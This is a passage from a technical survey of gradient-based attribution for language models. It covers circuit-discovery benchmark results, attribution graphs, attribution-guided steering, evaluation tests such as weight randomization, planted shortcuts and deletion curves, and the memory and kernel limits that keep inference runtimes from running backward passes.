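The table gives results for the John-and-Mary task. The last two rows come from a competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

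| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Real patching, edges | **0.02** | 0.49 | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | – |
| Attribution patching, components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | **0.01** | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, moving embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.01** | 1.85 | 1.63 | 2.08 |
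| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.03 | **0.01** | **0.01** | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| Average of EAP variants and a learned mask | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | **2.43** | **1.88** | – |
| EAP-IG with better edge selection | **0.02** | **0.01** | **0.01** | 1.89 | 1.71 | **2.39** |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with moving embeddings, run with only five steps, is the best of their baselines on average. It has a higher CPR than plain EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task, but on CMD it does better in four, worse in three and the same in four. Circuits built from whole components score badly partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes small circuits hard to build.

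Real patching, which the gradient methods approximate, does very well on GPT-2 but poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also measures each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together may not equal the sum of their individual effects. A more accurate approximation to patching therefore won't necessarily find a better circuit.

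The competition entries improved how the scores are used more than the scores themselves. One team found that the sign of an edge's EAP-IG score can flip between examples of the same task, and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. Changing the integration path has been less successful. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tried EAP-GP, a newer variant whose path is meant to avoid saturation. On the John-and-Mary task, the area under the faithfulness curve for EAP-GP was −0.97 on an ordinary model and −0.70 on an adversarially trained one, compared with 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG.

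*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that learns its ranking of components, and the method took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard in 2026. It trains one score per component with many backward passes, keeping a randomly chosen number of top components at each training step. Arora, Acharya and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 for edges, against 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own comparison, the method also significantly beat integrated gradients, AttnLRP and GIM.

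But an average CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out that logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. They add that large circuits dominate the measure and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Attribution patching of whole components did barely better than a random ranking on this task.

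*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that the learned method's higher CPR came mostly from such overshoot. It compared the learned method's component-level circuits with those from its own method across 12 model-task combinations. The sum of 1 − CMD was 1.0 for the learned method and 9.1 for its own, which works out to average CMDs of about 0.92 and 0.24. The leaderboard result is good evidence that the learned ranking finds components that push towards the right answer, but the resulting circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour well.

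### Attribution graphs

Patching methods score a model's existing units, but a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has up to 30 million units, called features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and every later one. They train the transcoder to reproduce the original blocks' outputs with few active features.

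A model with these substitutes, called the replacement model, only roughly matches the original. It chose the same next token as an 18-layer Anthropic research model on 50% of test prompts, excluding those where the original made its prediction with high confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model by adding the transcoder's errors back as constants and holding the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The local model's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt.

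With these quantities constant, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The strength of the edge from source s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to it. The software computes w with a backward pass that starts at t and lets no gradient through the original feed-forward blocks, attention weights or divisors. A single pass yields all the edges into t. For example, if one source has activation 2 and weight 1.5, another has activation 4 and weight −0.5, and an error term contributes 0.5, the edges are 3, −2 and 0.5, and the input to t is 1.5. Nothing is left over, because the derivative of a linear function is the same everywhere.

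That exactness applies only to the local replacement model. The original model may reach the same output by a different mechanism, and the error terms are unexplained contributions. Changing a source activation would also change the original model's attention, which the local model holds fixed.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with "N", and the model completes it with "DAG". The attribution graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters and on to the answer. "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out.

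Attribution graphs were checked by perturbing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The results generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Pruning typically removes 90% of a graph's nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so reading it takes work. The same is true of circuits from EAP and EAP-IG. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that these methods increasingly automate finding a circuit, but explaining it still largely takes human analysis.

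Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library needs a model with trained transcoders, and users can set features to chosen values to check a graph against the model's behaviour.

### Steering with gradients computed in advance

Some applications need gradients only once. GRAINS, the steering method of Nguyen and colleagues, uses token attributions to change how a model behaves, such as making its answers more truthful. The preparation takes about 50 example prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer:

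1. Score the prompt's tokens with integrated gradients for the contrast between the two answers.
2. Replace the three tokens with the highest positive scores by a baseline, run the model forward, and record how the activation at the last position changes in each layer. Do the same for the three most negative tokens.
3. For each layer, find the main direction of these changes across the examples with principal component analysis, separately for the positive and the negative tokens. The steering vector v is the positive direction minus the negative one.

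While the model generates text, the software replaces each activation h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength, and rescales the result to the length of h. This takes one addition and one rescaling per layer and position, with no backward pass.

The preparation takes little compute because Nguyen and colleagues use only five integration steps. With two answers per example, that comes to about 500 forward and backward passes. Five steps is far too few for accurate scores on a Llama model, but the method only has to find three tokens at each end of the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues report that steering improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.22% and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.12%. An older method that adds one fixed vector lowered the MMLU score by 17.78%.

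An inference-only runtime can apply the finished vectors if it allows changes to activations during the forward pass.

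## How far tests support gradient attributions

For most prompts, nobody knows which tokens a large model relied on, so researchers have to test attribution scores indirectly. They randomize the model's weights, insert evidence whose importance they know, or delete the tokens with the highest scores and see how the output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers:

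- **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compare each new saliency map with the original.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a second model until it fits more than 95% of them. This model has memorized its training set and can only guess on new images. Compare its maps with those of a model trained on the true labels.

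Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which weights the outputs of a late convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

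After Adebayo and colleagues randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from IG and gradient times input, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score had changed little. But the ranking by signed score became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplying by the input explains both results. For example, three pixels with values 0, 0.1 and 1 and gradients 3, −2 and 1 get gradient-times-input scores of 0, −0.2 and 1. With random gradients of −1, 2 and −2, the scores become 0, 0.2 and −2. The signs flip, but the order by absolute size stays the same because the pixel values mostly determine it.

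In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly objected to an earlier version of the study. They showed that IG passes the weight test if one compares signed rather than absolute scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022).

IG did better on text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the new and original IG scores was close to zero. They attribute the difference from images to the sum over a token's embedding entries, in which positive and negative products cancel. Embeddings also lack the visible structure of a picture. They averaged their measurements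 over only ten inputs, but the explanation is plausible. It applies to signed sums, and a score that takes a norm of the products might keep more of the input's structure.

### What the randomization test can't tell

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used to test it. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

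Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map has to differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture pairs an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depends only on the first group. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the trained model's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random model's maps highlighted both objects, so both methods pass the redesigned test. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than overall scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

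Binder and colleagues object instead to using the test to rank methods. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on their covariance, the degree to which they vary together. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they look maximally different and get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which raises their score whether or not they are informative.

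Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in the first group are at least ten times as large as those in the second. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that the second group outweighs a positive contribution from the first is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. After one late layer in a ResNet-34 was randomized, the network's logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. A transformer's residual stream is a skip connection around every block,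 so randomizing a single block should have a similarly limited effect.

In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradients and IG on the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and these forms of LRP did clearly better when the team blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 images and measured the drop in the classifier's output. Several members of the team invented LRP, so they had a stake in the result, though the argument about noise doesn't depend on it.

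They accept that a map should change when the model does, and recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method that outputs random numbers would pass both.

### Planted shortcuts

The correct attribution for the espresso pictures is known, because Yona and Greenfeld decided which half would determine the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did the same for text by adding artificial tokens to some of the training examples and setting the labels by a rule involving those tokens. In the simplest case, a single token determines the label. In harder cases, a token affects the label only if another one is present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens.

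If a model ignores the planted tokens, a faithful method should not rank them highly. Bastings and colleagues therefore first checked that the trained model had learned the rule, using test examples that could only be solved with it. They then measured how many of the planted tokens were among the top-scoring tokens. If the shortcut has two tokens and one of them is in the top two, the precision is 50%.

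Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an older type of network, the LSTM, and found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on single-token shortcuts. On BERT, gradient norms located the planted tokens much better than the signed dot product of gradient and input. In the verb-agreement test of Arras and colleagues, gradient norms again did better on BERT, but the dot product did better on Llama, so the BERT result is a poor guide to current models. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating their procedure for every new combination of task and model.

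Planted shortcuts give the clearest evidence of any of these tests, because a wrong score is plainly an error in the method. But the planted rules are artificially simple, so a method that finds one decisive token may still do badly when a model combines weak evidence from forty tokens.

### Deletion curves

A deletion test works on an ordinary model and ordinary text. It removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first. If f_k is the target after the removal of the top k of T tokens, plotting f_k against k/T gives the deletion curve. The area under it is approximately

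(1/T)(f₀/2 + f₁ + … + f_{T−1} + f_T/2).

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model's probability for its answer starts at 0.9. If removing tokens in one ranking's order gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, the area under the curve is 0.35. If another ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, the area is 0.575. The first ranking places the important token earlier, so its area is smaller. An insertion test starts from a baseline and adds tokens in the same order, so a better ranking makes the probability rise faster.

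Deletion tests are hard to interpret because models are trained to continue fluent sentences, not reviews with every third word missing or with zeros in place of embeddings. When the output changes, part of the change reflects the missing information and part reflects the effect of damaged text on the model. A ranking can do well by finding the tokens whose removal most damages the syntax. The result also depends on the filler, as Liu and colleagues found when they replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros.

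One remedy is to retrain the model on text with the top-scoring tokens masked and measure how much accuracy it loses. The training data then includes masked text, but the test is run on a different model from the one that produced the scores. Retraining a large language model for every attribution method would also take an impractical amount of compute.

### ReAGent: replacing tokens with plausible ones

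To keep the altered text natural, the attribution method in *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces part of the prompt with words predicted by RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. It then measures how much the probability of the next token changes. It repeats this with different parts of the prompt, updating the importance of each token each time. The method needs only forward passes and the output probabilities of the model under study.

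Zhao and Shan compared their method, ReAGent, with seven others, including gradient-based ones, on six decoder-only models of various sizes, and reported that ReAGent's scores were consistently more faithful. This was an early large comparison on models that generate text. Most earlier tests had used classifiers such as BERT.

They judged faithfulness with soft perturbations, which use the scores as probabilities instead of as a ranking. If a token has a score of 0.8, its embedding stays in the prompt with probability 0.8 and becomes zero otherwise. Two measures compare the results with a prompt in which every embedding is zero. Let D be the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the predicted distribution moves from the original one. Then

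Soft-NS = max(0, D_zero − D_keep) / D_zero

Soft-NC = D_remove / D_zero,

where D_keep is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay and D_remove is the distance when they tend to go. Higher is better for both. If zeroing the whole prompt moves the prediction by 0.8, while keeping the important tokens moves it by only 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75.

### Grad-ELLM: keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Grad-ELLM* that these measures compare methods unfairly. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the prompt, so the output stays closer to the original. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while saliency kept 21. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, against 0.087 for saliency, but the comparison is meaningless because the prompts kept with random scores were almost four times as long.

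Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Take four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.3. To keep half of the tokens on average, π must be 0.5. This requires α ≈ 0.46, which changes the scores to about 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. The order of the scores stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random maskings each, and take the area under the curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

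They also propose an attribution method, the Grad-ELLM of the title. In one attention layer, the score of token i is

H_i = ReLU(λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic),

where v_i is the token's value vector, w is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention block's output, and λ_i is a softened attention weight. They obtain λ_i by rescaling the query–key products to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying the softmax, which would give most tokens almost nothing. The method adds up the scores from several layers. The ReLU discards negative scores, so the method can't show that a token lowers the logit.

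The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The π-Soft columns cover five datasets. The last two columns cover three classification datasets and use how often the model's answer flips, so a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one is better for insertion.

| Method | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Mistral | Deletion, Llama (higher is better) | Insertion, Llama (lower is better) |
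|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | **0.548** | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Raw attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Saliency | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.334 | 0.401 | 0.265 | **0.144** |
| IG | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Value zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 | **0.286** | 0.150 |
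| ReAGent | – | – | – | – | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Grad-ELLM | **0.401** | **1.115** | **0.383** | 0.491 | 0.269 | 0.175 |

Grad-ELLM leads in three of the four π-Soft columns. But random scores come second on Llama by both measures and first on Mistral by π-Soft-NC, ahead of saliency, gradient times input and IG. The insertion results suggest that the problem is π-Soft rather than the standard methods, since all the gradient methods beat random scores there by a wide margin. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its reliance over many tokens, so random removal is unusually disruptive. That would not explain why random scores do so well on Llama.

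Some π-Soft-NC values are oddly high. For Llama on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the metric reached 2.46 with Grad-ELLM and 2.38 with random scores. A value above 1 means that zeroing part of the prompt changed the prediction more than zeroing all of it. The prediction seems to be changing because the text is damaged, the problem that soft perturbations were supposed to reduce. BoolQ also accounts for a large part of Llama's π-Soft-NC averages.

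Gradient methods did not do much better on the ordinary deletion tests. On both film-review datasets with Llama, deleting tokens in the order given by saliency or IG flipped the answer less often than deleting them at random. On BoolQ, both methods clearly beat random. ReAGent, which had come out ahead in Zhao and Shan's comparison, performed almost the same as random scores in both deletion and insertion. It also took 17.5 seconds per film review, compared with 0.63 for saliency and 6.45 for IG.

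### How the claims changed

In the first version of their paper, Huang and Chan claimed that Grad-ELLM "consistently achieves superior faithfulness" over other methods. The experiments they added later support a narrower claim. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC, at 0.420, but raw attention scores 0.416. On π-Soft-NS, Grad-ELLM scores 0.593, below attention (0.619), saliency (0.603), IG (0.601) and gradient times input (0.595). Huang and Chan now describe it as competitive on this measure and argue that no single measure is enough.

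They also added a test with fixed attention. It stores the attention weights from the original run and reuses them for the altered prompts, so that removing a token takes away its content but can't redirect attention elsewhere. Under this condition, the gradient methods clearly beat random scores on π-Soft-NS:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.482 | 0.476 |
| ReAGent | 0.506 | 0.487 |
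| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.527 |
| Raw attention | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| IG | 0.571 | 0.541 |
| Saliency | 0.575 | **0.553** |
| Gradient times input | **0.582** | 0.551 |

Grad-ELLM falls behind all three standard gradient methods on this test. This suggests that redirected attention in damaged prompts accounts for much of the strange behaviour in the main test. Gradient methods do better on this test partly because it removes an effect that they capture badly, so the result can't show that they describe the unmodified model well.

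The choice of layers also changed. The first version summed 32 layers by default. The later text describes picking the best of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers for each dataset and model, using the same measures as the comparison, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over the other methods. The softened attention weights don't clearly help. Replacing them with ordinary ones raises the deletion score on Llama from 0.269 to 0.284 and leaves it at about 0.27 on Mistral.

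### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree about which token matters most, even when they start from the same gradient. In the earlier example "the dog was", three ways of scoring the same gradient each ranked a different token first. Someone must decide whether the score should measure sensitivity or the effect of removing the token before an experiment can determine which of them is correct.

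Tests only partly resolve the disagreement, because their results also conflict. In Huang and Chan's deletion test on Llama, raw attention was near the top on film reviews, scoring 0.257 on IMDb against 0.168 for saliency. On BoolQ, with the same model, saliency scored higher, at 0.296 against 0.239 for attention. A method that works on one task may therefore not work on another.

Other recent comparisons disagree just as much. IG did poorly in Liu and colleagues' ablation tests, but Nguyen and colleagues found it the most reliable method. The ranking of GIM and AttnLRP depends on the model.

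Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, favours IG over attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, and over SHAP, which estimates contributions by altering the input many times. IG highlighted words such as "wonderful", while attention rollout highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the sentence. This is weak evidence because Kancharla used one small classifier and judged the methods partly by whether the highlighted words made sense to a person. If the classifier had relied on punctuation, IG's explanation would have been wrong despite looking sensible.

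The results support using gradients to suggest tokens worth checking, particularly where the method has passed a planted-shortcut test on the same model and task. They don't justify trusting the exact order of the scores, or choosing a method because it scored best on a benchmark with a different model.

### An impossibility theorem

Better benchmarks won't remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some questions can't be answered from certain attribution scores. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both the completeness and linearity axioms, including SHAP and IG with a fixed baseline.

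A user must use the scores to decide which of two claims about the model near the input is true, for example whether a slight increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. The user's success can be measured by adding the probability of a correct answer when the first claim is true to the probability of a correct answer when the second is true. Flipping a coin gives a total of 1. According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

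A one-variable example shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = min(3x, 2 − x).

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for x in each case. But near the input, f₁ rises and f₂ falls, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. The same problem occurs with more features. If the model is a sum g₁(x₁) + … + g_n(x_n), IG gives feature i a score of g_i(x_i) − g_i(x′_i). This depends only on the endpoints, so reshaping each g_i between them doesn't change any score.

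The theorem assumes that the class of models contains functions whose slope changes between the baseline and the input. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can represent them. Linear models have a constant slope, so for them the score divided by the change in the feature is exactly that slope. The theorem also assumes that the question concerns behaviour near the input, with the baseline further away. Its guarantee is about the worst case. It shows that a complete and linear score can't rule out that a trained language model behaves like f₂ near a real prompt, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

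IG still divides the total change from the baseline, as completeness requires. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. At x = 1, the gradient of f₂ is −1, which correctly shows that the output is falling. But it predicts large changes poorly. Extending that slope back to the baseline gives an output of 2 instead of 0. Developers can also train a model to have misleading gradients while keeping its predictions almost the same.

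Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question before querying the model directly. The output of f₂ falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.99 at x = 1.01, so two forward evaluations are enough to find the local direction.

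## What a backward pass needs and what inference runtimes leave out

A backward pass finds the slopes for millions of embedding entries at once, but most software that serves large models can't run one. To save time and memory, this software discards, or never creates, what a backward pass needs. The amount of arithmetic isn't the obstacle, since differentiating with respect to the input takes only about as much computation as the forward pass.

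### A record, a rule for every operation, and saved values

A backward pass needs a record of which operations ran and where their inputs came from. PyTorch, the library most developers use to build language models, makes this record during the forward pass unless the programmer turns recording off. The backward pass then follows the record from the output back to the embeddings.

Every operation on that route also needs a derivative rule, which somebody has to program. For example, the feed-forward block of a Llama-style model computes two vectors, a and b, from the same input and combines them entry by entry as y = SiLU(a)·b. If g is the gradient of the target with respect to y, the gradient with respect to a is g·b·SiLU′(a), and the gradient with respect to b is g·SiLU(a). A patch to ggml, the tensor library used by the runtime llama.cpp, added this rule only for models that keep a and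 b in separate tensors (arrays of numbers). The patched code stops with an error for other gating functions.

The two formulas use a and b, so those values have to be available when the backward pass reaches the layer. Because the backward pass starts at the last layer, values from the first layer have to stay in memory the longest.

### Recording switched off, buffers reused

vLLM runs its models with PyTorch's recording switched off. Without a record, the software can overwrite a layer's intermediate values as soon as the next layer has its input, so a forward pass through 80 layers needs working memory for only about one. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe how tightly serving systems budget GPU memory. Most of what the weights leave free goes to large batches and to the key-value cache, which stores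 the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them for each new token. Anything that keeps a tensor alive for longer competes for that space.

The key-value cache can't replace the saved activations. When the model predicts token 500, a backward pass could compute how the target changes with the cached keys and values of the first 499 tokens. But it couldn't continue to the embeddings, because the cache doesn't contain the activations that produced those keys and values.

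### Forward-only kernels

Switching recording back on wouldn't be enough, because many of the programs that vLLM runs on the GPU, called kernels, have no derivative rule.

Attention is the most important case. The standard calculation writes a table of attention weights to the GPU's main memory, with one entry for every pair of tokens. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks and keeps only running totals. Suppose a query attends to three keys whose exponentiated scores are 6, 2 and 12, with the first two keys in one block. After that block, the running sum is 8 and the provisional weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The third key raises the sum to 20, which makes the final weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The kernel rescales its partial output to match and never writes the weights to main memory.

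A backward pass is still possible. The training version of FlashAttention saves the logarithm of each query's sum (here ln 20) and recomputes any weight from it, for example exp(ln 6 − ln 20) = 0.3. Serving runtimes use different kernels, which use a table to find keys and values in blocks scattered around GPU memory. Developers generally write only the forward pass for these kernels, since serving never runs a backward pass.

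Other fused kernels, which combine several operations, cause similar problems. One of vLLM's kernels adds a block's output to the residual stream and normalizes the sum, overwriting its inputs. The backward pass needs that sum to compute the derivative of the normalization, but the next block's kernel overwrites it.

When an operation has no backward rule, PyTorch may print a warning and treat the operation's output as a constant instead of raising an error. If this happens at every attention kernel, gradients can still flow down the residual stream at the last position, so the last token gets a plausible score, but every earlier token gets exactly zero because attention is the only route from those tokens to the prediction.

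### Captured graphs and split weights

Each kernel launch takes a little time on the CPU, and a large model launches many kernels for every token. Runtimes therefore capture the sequence of launches once as a CUDA graph and replay it on the GPU. Blum and colleagues note that a replay uses the same tensor shapes and memory addresses as the capture, so engines capture a separate graph for each of several batch sizes. A CUDA graph lists kernels to launch but contains no derivative rules, so it isn't the record that a backward pass needs. Programmers can capture a backward pass the same way, but only if they have kernels for it.

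Large models also need several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix, and the GPUs exchange partial results at fixed points. For example, an input x might go to two GPUs, where one computes 3x and the other −x. If the target's gradient at both outputs is 1, the first GPU computes a gradient of 3 for x and the second computes −1. The correct gradient is their sum, 2, so the GPUs have to communicate here in the backward pass. The forward pass needs no communication at this point, and inference code doesn't include any.

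Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) point out in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that such systems also spread hidden states across devices and discard them during generation. This makes even forward-only analysis awkward, and a backward pass needs far more of those states.

### The memory for 80 layers and 4,096 tokens

The memory needed for saved values depends a lot on whether the weights are frozen. Consider a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 attention heads, running on a prompt of 4,096 tokens in 16-bit numbers. Like many recent models, it shares keys and values between heads, so it has only 8 sets of them per layer, each 128 entries wide. The key-value cache takes

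2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 GB,

where the first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes per entry.

For training, Korthikanti and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate the saved values of one layer at

sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes,

where s is the sequence length, b the number of sequences, h the width and a the number of heads. The second term in the brackets comes from the tables of attention weights and equals 160 here. That gives 6.5 GB per layer and 521 GB in total, or 388 times the size of the cache.

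Attribution needs to store much less than training does. In a linear layer, only the weight gradient depends on the layer's input, so when the weights are frozen, the software can discard that input unless another backward rule needs it. It can also discard the masks for dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training. A fused attention kernel with a backward rule avoids storing the tables of attention weights.

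The table breaks down the formula in multiples of sbh bytes, which is about 33.6 million bytes here.

| Saved values in one layer | Training, standard attention | Frozen weights, fused attention |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalization steps | 4 | 4 |
| Input to the query, key and value matrices | 2 | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6 | 6 |
| Output of the attention heads | 2 | 2 |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 2 | 0 |
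| Feed-forward units before the activation function | 8 | 8 |
| Feed-forward units after it | 8 | 0 |
| Dropout masks outside attention | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weights, with their dropout | 160 | 0 |
| Total per layer | 194 | 20 |
| Total for 80 layers | 521 GB | 54 GB |

The attention output stays in the right-hand column because the fused backward kernel uses it. The formula assumes an older design in which every head has its own keys and values. A Llama-style model stores less for keys and values but has two vectors in its gated feed-forward block, so its total is about 60 GB with efficient kernels.

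Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use much further. The software keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes everything else, one layer at a time, as the backward pass reaches it. The inputs to the 80 layers take 5.4 GB and the layer being recomputed takes another 0.7 GB, for a total of about 6 GB. Keeping only every third layer's input reduces the total to about 3.8 GB. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, so an attribution run takes about as much computation as three forward passes instead of two.

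Desai and colleagues calculated that storing one activation vector per token and layer takes 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens in a model of the same width and depth. This scales to the same 5.4 GB at 4,096 tokens.

Six gigabytes is small next to the roughly 140 GB that the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model occupy. On a busy server, however, that space has to come out of the key-value cache, whose size limits how many requests can run at once. Blum and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3.1-70B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. The autoencoders occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Returning that memory to the cache let the server handle about 50 requests at a time instead of 35.

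Integrated gradients needs no more memory than a single gradient if the steps run one after another. Running 50 steps as one batch takes about 50 times as much.

### Quantized weights and rounded activations

Many served models are quantized, meaning their weights are rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. They can still be differentiated, because the rounding happens before the prompt arrives and the rounded matrix Ŵ is therefore a constant. The layer computes z = Ŵx, and its input gradient is Ŵᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to z. This gradient is exact for the quantized model but differs from the original model's gradient.

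To send gradients through a quantized layer, the software needs a kernel that multiplies by the transpose of the packed matrix, or one that unpacks the matrix first. The fine-tuning method QLoRA depends on such a kernel to train small 16-bit adapters through a frozen 4-bit model. A tutorial for Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, also computes gradient attributions for a 4-bit Llama 2. Forward-only 4-bit kernels lack gradients because their developers did not implement the backward pass.

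Rounding the activations is different because it happens during the forward pass. If a layer rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1, then 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3. The rounded value is a step function of the input, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the derivative doesn't exist. An exact backward pass would therefore carry no gradient back through the rounding step. Training software usually treats this step as if it had a slope of 1, a method called the straight-through estimator. The resulting gradient follows the overall trend of the step function but isn't the exact derivative of the served function.

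Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic also produces a step function, with finer steps. Automatic differentiation leaves this rounding out of the gradient too, but the rounding affects finite differences because they compare the model's actual outputs.

### llama.cpp's partial backward pass

"Inference-only" is a matter of degree. Hugging Face's Transformers library can serve a model, but its models are ordinary PyTorch code, so a user can get gradients by calling them directly with recording on. TensorRT-LLM is near the other end because it compiles the model into an engine that keeps no PyTorch record. llama.cpp falls between the two.

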